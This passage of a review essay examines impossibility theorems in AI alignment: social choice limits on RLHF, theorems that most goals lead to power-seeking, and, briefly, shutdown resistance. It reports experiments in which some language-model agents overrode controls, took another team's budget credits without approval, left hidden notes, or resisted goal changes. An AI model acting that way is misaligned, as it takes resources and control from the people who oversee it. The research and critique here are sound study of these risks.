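In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) set aside Arrow's theorem because its constraints may not apply to AI systems, and relied instead on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a world of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding a huge number of people with lives barely worth living shouldn't make the world worse. If enough people are added, a world of the same size where everyone is equally well off, at a level just above that of the added people, seems at least as good. Raising everyone a little more makes that world better, though all the lives are still barely worth living, so the last world is better than the first. This conflicts with many people's belief that some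 very happy world is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living, however large.

This theorem depends on completeness, the assumption that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A reward model satisfies completeness because it gives each outcome a number, so Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't avoid the problem. He proposes that AI systems treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two steps in the cycle must then become uncertain, because if only one did, transitivity would still determine it from the others. A system that can't rank its options still needs some way to act, such as asking a person, and Eckersley concedes that none of the available methods is ideal. The theorem hardly matters for a chatbot that answers coding questions, but he argues that systems for allocating medical care already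 face small versions of the problem. The theorem doesn't require people to disagree, since one person can hold all the conflicting principles.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's liberal paradox to RLHF. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides whether to read the book, Prude declines and Lewd reads it, even though both would prefer that Prude read it. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people control over a private matter each.

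Mishra concludes that any AI built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem doesn't support this, because it guarantees a conflict only for some combinations of preferences, and a rule can resolve the conflict by overriding the unanimous preference instead of a private one. If Prude and Lewd each had their own chatbot, each could control what it showed them, though there would be another arrangement that both preferred. Mishra's own example, about three statements a model might make about a political party, contains no conflict as printed, because one of the statements satisfies every condition. Mishra's more modest practical advice is that developers should disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups.

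Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that receives everyone's full ranking, but training data contain a few comparisons from a few people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models such limited data as a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. When each issue has three or more possible outcomes and any combination of collective rankings is allowed, no method satisfies probabilistic versions of Pareto and independence together with a convergence condition. When each issue has only two outcomes and the sample is large enough, majority voting comes close to the best possible average agreement with the population.

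Qiu classifies the comparisons used in AI training as two-outcome cases, which is favorable for average agreement but doesn't rule out Condorcet's cycle. When majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, a model that ranks the answers can match the majority on at most two of the three comparisons. In Condorcet's example, the best ranking agrees with 56% of the raters' choices, compared with 67% for following the majority on every pair.

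The most sweeping of these papers, *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), defines universal moral alignment as giving only answers that every cultural group finds acceptable. It argues that this is impossible if groups disagree and the model isn't allowed to avoid the question. But its formal assumption about disagreement is only that one group accepts some answer that another rejects, and two such groups may still share an acceptable answer. If one group eats anything and another eats only vegetables, they disagree about meat, but a vegetable stew suits both. The conclusion follows only if there is a situation in which no answer is acceptable to everyone, and assuming that makes the conclusion true almost by definition.

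Habib and colleagues also argue that a compromise can leave every group dissatisfied. Suppose each of *N* groups gives its own favourite answer an approval of 1 and every other answer 0.1, and is satisfied if its average approval of the model's answers is at least 0.5. A model that chooses evenly among the favourites gets 0.1 + 0.9/*N* from each group. This satisfies both groups when there are two (0.55), but none when there are three (0.4). However, a model that always gave the first group's favourite would have the same total approval and would satisfy that group completely. Habib and colleagues derive the even split from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about voters misreporting their preferences under voting rules that don't use chance, and doesn't imply an even split.

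Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, identify differences between voting and RLHF that affect how the classic theorems apply. An election has to produce one result from whatever preferences the voters have, while RLHF developers can ask raters for more information, let a model vary its answers, and give different users different models. Each of these choices changes an assumption behind the impossibility claims.

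### Cycles among raters

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is tied, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that if at least three raters rank answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, and a language model can generate any number of answers.

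Liu and colleagues extended this result to the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight and each rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. The result holds if the weights stay within fixed bounds. With three raters, the chance that some answer beats all the others is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers. They conclude that, with high probability, reward models can't accurately capture human preferences.

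That conclusion depends on keeping the number of raters fixed. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is λ<sub>*i*</sub>/(λ<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*j*</sub>), where λ is an answer's weight. A majority therefore always prefers the answer with the larger weight, so the population has no cycle. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward can represent the population's preferences exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a panel of three has a majority for it only 65% of the time, while a panel of 101 does about 98% of the time. A developer could therefore remove many of the cycles by hiring more raters.

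*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the theorem backwards, as proof that cycles become nearly certain as the pool of annotators grows. The correct version has the opposite practical implications.

Real populations needn't follow the Luce model, and Condorcet's example shows that a cycle can persist however many people take part. How often cycles occur among raters is an empirical question. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a well-known test of language models, but the "voters" there are measures such as accuracy and running time. These conflict by design, since faster models are often less accurate, so the result is little evidence about people. Cycles are rare in elections, but that doesn't show they are rare among raters, who may judge answers on accuracy, tone and length at once.

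When majority preferences form a cycle, RLHF can produce an arbitrary winner. In Condorcet's example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B and B with C gives A the highest reward, although most raters prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to show that the learned reward depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

### More information from each rater

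Like Arrow's voters, raters who compare two answers don't report how strongly they feel. Their choices can still contain some information about strength of preference if they choose less consistently between answers they like about equally. Halpern and colleagues review work that measures the remaining loss as distortion. This is the average satisfaction that the best policy could achieve divided by the average that a given method achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. The calculation puts every rater's satisfaction on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes that satisfaction can be compared between people, which Arrow did not assume.

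Let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of RLHF, without the penalty for moving away from the original model, is at least about η and at most on the order of η². No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee better than about η/2. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable because a perfectly reliable rater chooses the same way whether the preference is slight or overwhelming, so the data contain no information about its strength.

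A second comparison from each rater can help show whether raters are indifferent or divided. Suppose half the raters choose each of two answers. They might all be nearly indifferent, or they might belong to two camps that strongly disagree. The data look the same if each rater makes only one comparison. If each makes two, a rater's first choice helps predict the second only if there are camps. Under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how preferences are distributed in the population. Developers could then choose an answer that everyone finds acceptable over one that delights half the raters and angers the rest, even if raters like the two equally on average.

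*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader programme that includes collecting other kinds of data. It points out that, since Arrow, social choice theorists have studied how to combine rankings as well as approvals, grades, probabilities and judgements about propositions. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises the argument, disagreement won't go away, so developers should choose a principled way of combining feedback instead of searching for one true preference.

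### Varying the answer

Arrow's framework requires a definite ranking, but language models already produce their answers partly at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose using this randomness to implement maximal lotteries, a voting method that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, if we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, raters on average prefer the first at least as often as the second.

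Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. Against a model that always answers B, the lottery wins by 20 points when it picks A, 4/7 of the time, and loses by 40 points when it picks C, 2/7 of the time, so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against a model that always answers A or always answers C. Maximal lotteries always exist, and adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities, although adding a near-copy can. Their distortion is about η/2, which is the best possible.

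Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer to those of a competing model. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that Nash learning handled majorities, cycles and irrelevant alternatives better than standard RLHF. They cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random method that satisfies suitably modified versions of the main conditions in Arrow's theorem.

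The random element doesn't generally protect minorities. If one answer beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the example with five raters the model would answer A every time and the other two raters would never get the answer they prefer. One alternative is to reflect each group's preferences in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a family of rules with this aim, but finds that all except an extreme case can contradict a consistent majority ranking. A developer may therefore have to choose between proportional influence for minorities and deference to majorities, though both are reasonable aims.

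Giving different people different models avoids many of these conflicts. Developers can train a separate reward for each group of raters, or adjust a shared reward to each user from a few of their choices. Habib and colleagues' argument is much weaker if a model can tell which group it is talking to and each group cares only about the answers it receives. The argument is strong again when groups care about what the model tells others, as Prude cared about Lewd's reading. For example, people may reasonably object to a model helping strangers with dangerous chemistry, whereas the tone a user prefers is a private matter. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may reinforce what users already believe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between these alternatives and social choice are not yet settled practice.

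### When everyone agrees

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, Borda's rule never ranks B above A. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry method, or a wide class of similar methods, can rank B above A. Their proof covers linear rewards, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights.

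To see how, suppose the two features in their construction are detail and courtesy. Most raters like detail but care much more about courtesy, while the rest dislike detail and ignore courtesy. One answer is slightly less detailed and slightly more courteous than another, so everyone prefers it, the majority because it is more courteous and the minority because it is less detailed. But the reward must use the same weights for all the answers in the dataset. In the construction, detail alone accounts for the raters' choices between the answers that differ most, so the fitted reward gives detail a positive weight and courtesy almost none. The answer that everyone prefers therefore gets the lower score.

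This failure arises because a reward model has to generalise to answers that no rater has seen, so it can't set each answer's score independently. Halpern and colleagues report that others have extended the result to more flexible reward models. The result still shows only that the failure exists in constructed examples, and doesn't establish how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

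Ge and colleagues also found a rule that avoids the failure. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each position it considers the answers that a linear reward could put there and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule never contradicts a unanimous preference, and it follows the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a linear reward can express it. It is efficient to compute, but they present it as a theoretical result and didn't try to outperform existing systems. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry method, on both synthetic and real data.

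Arrow's theorem allows for an AI that perfectly follows one person's ranking, which Arrow would call a dictatorship. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The voting theorems limit how fairly one system can treat people who want incompatible things, and developers who train a single model for a billion users can't escape that limit entirely. But the theorems don't imply that an AI will disobey everyone or pursue goals that none of its raters had.

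## Theorems that most goals lead to power-seeking

Unlike the voting theorems, the power-seeking theorems might pose a problem even for an AI that serves only one person, because they concern what a capable agent would do with almost any goal. Here misalignment means acting against the wishes of the agent's designers, for example by avoiding a shutdown or, in the worst case, permanently disempowering humanity.

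The idea that most goals lead to power-seeking predates the theorems. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. Later writers often group these intermediate goals together as power.

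Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs the even stronger claim that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

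### Visits, options and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the theorems that most later ones build on. The theorems are about Markov decision processes. In the paper's small example, an agent at a junction has three moves. One shuts it down for good. The other two lead to rooms that it can't leave, each with two spots. The agent can stay at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room, where it has to return to that spot after each visit to the other.

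Turner and colleagues define a policy's visit distribution as a list of how often it brings the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each count by the reward at that state and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, an agent that stays at one spot from the start has a count of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, at that spot. An agent that alternates between two spots has a count of 4/3 at the first and 2/3 at the second. An agent that has shut down has only one possible visit distribution, since it stays off whatever its policy. An agent at the left-hand room's resting spot has two, and an agent in the right-hand room has three, although one of the three, alternating forever, is never better than both of the others.

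More visit distributions mean more options, and the formal definition of power measures what those options are worth. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. In symbols, with γ for the discount rate (1/2 in the example above),

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

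Suppose every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent gets the reward for being off at every step, which is 1/2 on average, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can choose the better of two spots. The larger of two of these rewards is 2/3 on average, so the room's power is 2/3. The left-hand room's resting spot has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can use the second spot only every other step. Power in this sense needn't involve other people, and even a bus pass gives its owner some by adding places they can go.

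### Every goal has a twin

These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded only being off, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore don't rely on any one distribution of goals. They take a goal, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action. They call this set of goals an orbit.

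To illustrate the count, suppose the hall in the example of the cleaning robot with two doors also has an off switch. The robot can end up off, in the kitchen or in the bedroom, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 per minute in some order. There are six possible orders, so the orbit has six members.

| Off | Kitchen | Bedroom | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | off |
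| 5 | 10 | 0 | kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | bedroom |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | bedroom |

For either goal that favours being off, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for the kitchen gives a goal that favours the kitchen, and swapping it with the reward for the bedroom gives one that favours the bedroom. The two goals that favour being off therefore produce four different goals that favour staying on. So for any three different rewards, goals that favour staying on outnumber the others by at least two to one.

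The proof for the larger environment works in the same way. If the left-hand room is better for a goal, swapping the two rooms' rewards produces a goal for which the right-hand room is better. But for some goals, the right-hand room is better both before and after the swap. Suppose a goal gives 1 to the right-hand spot whose counterpart on the left can't be a resting place, 0.7 to the left-hand resting spot, and 0 to everything else. In the long run, the agent can average 1 per step in the right-hand room and 0.7 in the left-hand room. After the swap, it can average only 0.5 in the left-hand room, because it can collect the reward of 1 only every other step, but 0.7 in the right-hand room. If all rewards are independent and uniform and the agent maximises its long-run average, the right-hand room is best for about 47% of goals, the left-hand room for 29% and shutdown for 24%.

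Some of the theorems hold for any discount rate, but they require one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of another. The result about shutdown holds in many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to avoid shutdown because it is only one of the states the agent could end up in. For example, a Pac-Man player about to run into a ghost will reach the "game over" screen by continuing, but could reach thousands of other outcomes by turning away. Turning away is therefore better under most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

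An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one move gives access to three final states and has power 3/4, while the alternative gives access to only two of them and has power 2/3. The alternative is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first move is a detour unless the agent prefers the third state.

### What equal weighting leaves out

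The theorems assume an optimal policy, which real agents almost never have in complicated environments. They also assume symmetry, which can fail if one room has a slippery floor that sometimes moves the agent at random. Then perhaps neither room contains an exact copy of the other. Turner and colleagues hope that results for "almost similar" options will follow, and a small difference in the floor probably wouldn't change the conclusion much.

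The most important assumption is that every permutation in an orbit has equal weight. Suppose training gives 99% probability to the first goal in the robot's table, in which being off is worth 10, and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other five. The second goal also favours being off, so the robot prefers being off with probability 99.2%. The theorem is still correct, since four of the six goals favour staying on, but it predicts nothing about this robot.

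The theorem also covers uncertainty about the robot's goal, but we still can't use it to predict what the robot will do. Of the six permutations of the probability distribution over goals, four put 99% on a goal that favours staying on, but the robot's actual distribution is one of the other two. The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar weakness, since they give equal weight to every function. The power-seeking theorems assume less, because they need equal weights only within each orbit and allow some orbits to be much likelier than others. But a developer who trains an agent to shut down on request is trying to change the weights within an orbit.

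Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They note in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also think it may be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

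### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any process that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if we can permute every setting that leads to the first set and get a setting that leads to the second. If *n* different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, the settings that lead to the second set outnumber those that lead to the first by at least *n* to one. The robot's table is a case with *n* = 2.

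Many decision-making processes that are far from optimal meet the theorems' conditions. One example chooses an outcome according to an arbitrary number from 1 to 6, and picks death only if the number is 1. Another learns by trial and error which of several actions gives the most reward. An agent that always picks the same outcome, whatever its setting, doesn't meet the conditions.

Their longest example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players explore rooms and collect treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learns to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so changing the rewards can't retarget it. A better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, this algorithm may train an agent that takes the key and stays there. Swapping the two values makes it train an agent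 that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach an agent many tasks. They wrote in 2022 that agents were harmless mainly because they couldn't manage the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. Agents can now do far more, so this is much less reassuring than it was.

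The 2022 theorem still counts settings equally, and it applies only between particular sets of outcomes. A robot that accepts any cleaning job but always obeys its off switch would be retargetable from the kitchen to the bedroom, but not from shutting down to staying on. Turner and Tadepalli list such cases among those their results don't cover, along with agents aligned with people's interests. The theorem doesn't address whether developers can build a capable agent that is flexible about tasks but always obeys its off switch, which is an open engineering question.

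Turner later came to think that optimal policies were a misleading way to study alignment. A critic of his early results had objected online that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, so it is a poor guide to agents that have to learn. Turner replied that a simplified model was a sensible first step, but he has since written that the critic was right and that ignoring the point made his own work less useful. He also thinks the first paper wrongly assumed that a trained agent tries to obtain reward. Reward changes an agent's network during training, but the resulting agent may aim at something else or at nothing in particular. Turner still values the theorems as results about agents that plan towards internal goals, and considers the 2022 version more applicable to real training.

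### Goals that training leaves open

If a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward function, we need to know which goals training can produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the set of training-compatible goals, which are all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states, none of which it saw in training. Training does not constrain the rewards of unseen states, so permuting those rewards gives another training-compatible goal, and the counting argument applies again.

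In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step is worth a single reward of 20, which outweighs a reward of 10 for shutting down. Even a state that takes ten steps to reach counts as about 3.9 visits after discounting, if the agent can then stay there. Krakovna and Kramar prove that if *n* reachable states each count for more than one visit, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals. That share is at least half with one such state, 90% with nine and 99% with ninety-nine.

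They list their assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the goals compatible with training, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and from the new situation the agent cannot reach anything it saw in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that they constructed a setting in which most compatible goals disfavour shutdown, and left open exactly how to count the goals.

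The random draw is again the least realistic assumption, and Krakovna and Kramar's own illustration is evidence against it. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training can therefore fail to settle which goal an agent learns, and the agent can learn the wrong one, which is a real problem. But an agent with random rewards for all the unseen states would have had no particular reason to run to the end of the level. Training instead produced one of the two simplest goals that fitted the data, much as simple functions fit most real data better than random ones do.

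Developers also have partial control over whether the assumption about unfamiliar states holds. If training includes many situations in which the agent can shut down, the goals compatible with training have to fit what it did in those situations. Some situations will still be new, and the theorem correctly implies that training data alone can't settle what an agent does in them. That depends on how the agent generalises, which researchers have to study directly.

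### Dreamland

Thorstad's most instructive objection concerns what counts as one outcome. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep, and can move freely between states but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Suppose the robot's off switch leads to nine dreams, and the eleven possible endings all have different rewards. A dream then has the highest reward in nine of every eleven permutations of those rewards, or 82%, compared with one in three when there was a single off state.

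Thorstad thinks his opponents face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then agents are easy to make harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, they give up the method of counting states, which the result for a single shutdown state also relied on. The second response is surely right. An agent that cares about kitchens has no reason to prefer counting 40 sheep to counting 41, but many natural goals distinguish a clean kitchen from a clean bedroom. That is a good reason to distinguish many states of the world and only a few states of shutdown, but it depends on what we know about which goals are natural. Any conclusion about real agents therefore needs evidence about the goals that training produces, which the theorem doesn't provide.

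Thorstad makes a related point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more ways of reassigning the values that favour crime. But the number of bad options had little to do with how he acquired his values, so it doesn't show that he was lucky not to become a criminal.

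It is less clear that AI systems acquire values as reliably. Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise a badly specified goal, but what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence about what an agent does during a long task. Thorstad's arguments show that the theorems don't establish a tendency to seek catastrophic amounts of power, but trained agents could still have one.

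### From keeping options to taking over

An agent can also keep its options open without disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a good position to do so, and being in that position gives it power in Turner and colleagues' sense without harming anyone. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people may remove some of an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

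Gallow examines what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. According to Clark, who disagrees with him on other points, Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. These are only biases, and their size depends on how we select the desires. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival.

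Clark replies that the argument for survival doesn't need such a bias. If a goal takes a year to achieve, an agent that stops after a month will have achieved less of it, whatever the distribution of goals. This argument works for goals that require the agent's own continued work, but not for goals that people or copies of the agent could finish. Clark also concedes that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't a prediction. An agent may have a reason to keep running and a much stronger reason to do as its operators ask.

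### What holds for any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the best defence of the thesis against these critics, partly because he makes a weaker claim. He doesn't assume that rewards accumulate over time, only that an agent has a utility function over final outcomes and maximises its expected value. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events. At any point, each available strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

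Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and asks how likely an agent with a randomly generated utility function is to choose the more powerful of two situations. Random generation means that no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent that finds two situations equally good picks one at random.

| What the more powerful situation offers | Chance that the agent picks it |
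|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | above 1/2 |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | 1 |
| Every lottery the other offers after swapping outcomes, and more | at least 1/2 |
| The same after swapping outcomes, with room to improve in every direction | above 1/2 |

The proofs of the first two results don't depend on treating outcomes equally, so the 99% example is no objection to them. If an agent gains options and loses none, it can do at least as well as before, whatever its goal. If the extra options allow an improvement in every direction, as more money or computing power might, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will want them and will accept at least a small risk to get them. These results also cover information, since an agent can ignore what it learns. They cover survival too, if an agent that stays alive can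 do nothing and thereby bring about whatever would have happened without it. Gallow wrote that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that his first two results are elementary, but they do show which parts of the thesis are secure.

But they apply to few real choices. Most decisions close off some options while opening others, and then the equal treatment of outcomes is critical again. Even if we assume equal treatment, we can't rank every pair of situations by power in a way that predicts what agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can remove any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of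 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which situation a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether most agents like many outcomes or few. Tarsney proved that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem, however we define power.

The problem goes away when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could expect to do better with anything else. How much an agent would risk for it depends on its alternatives. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. If its prospects without seizing power are worth 0.3, it should try whenever the chance of success is above 30%, but if they are worth 0.95, it should try only above 95%. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts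 most about agents that have a good chance of near-total control and poor prospects otherwise, and little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can get close to absolute power and pursuing it means giving up a lot.

Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that advanced AI is dangerous. He leaves out agents that dislike power for its own sake, and he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like randomly generated goals. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would accept anyone's suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney adds that the exact probabilities may matter less than they seem to, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. That is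 fair, but none of the theorems gives 50% or any other figure for an agent that people have trained.

### Power-seeking in language-model agents

Some recent experiments measure how often trained agents do such things. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven office and computing tasks in a realistic simulated workspace. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking resources, overriding a control that would stop the work, or leaving hidden notes for later sessions. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. It could ask for more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran each version three times per model, 1,680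 runs in all. They scored almost all the runs by the final state of the workspace, not by what the model said.

The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs. They took shortcuts 17% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Such large differences between developers' models would be surprising if training had little effect on which goals an agent ends up with.

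In the basic version of the tasks, which forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the number rose to 37 of 210, or 18%. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task than if it did. These results support the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, that agents are more likely to do something when it helps them achieve a goal.

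But most agents didn't take the shortcut when the official route was blocked. An agent that cared only about finishing its task, and was able to take the shortcut, would have taken it every time. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. Some of the agents that held back may have failed to find a way around the controls, so the 18% figure could understate how willing agents were to take the shortcut. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on three of the blocked tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked.

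Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put leading models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for five kinds of behaviour, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and concealment. After using human judgements to correct for errors in the automatic scoring, they estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5% across models. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to the test missing obvious cases. The rates aren't directly comparable with those of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, because the two benchmarks count different things. Other studies, such as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), ask models how they would handle a situation and have another model grade the answers, but a written answer is weaker evidence than an action.

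Both experiments suggest that current training produces agents that seldom seek power in ordinary work. If equal weighting described their goals, we would expect the opposite. The experiments tell us much less about the case where Tarsney's argument is strongest, because no agent in a simulated office can gain near-absolute power. The most capable models have also improved since the tests, and if Turner and Tadepalli are right about retargetability, power-seeking could increase with capability. Azarm and Wei also found that resistance to goal changes was more pronounced than power-seeking. They count this resistance as a separate failure, but keeping one's present goals was on Bostrom's original list and is one of the two tendencies that survive Gallow's criticism.

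## Theorems that agents resist or manipulate shutdown

Turner and colleagues counted goals and found that most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Other theorems start from a single agent's preferences and give conditions under which it would interfere with its own off switch. Misalignment here means that the agent's operators can't count on being able to turn it off, and even a slight effort by the agent to influence the switch is a failure. In this work, an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, whether or not it wants anything in the ordinary sense.

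### The off-button problem

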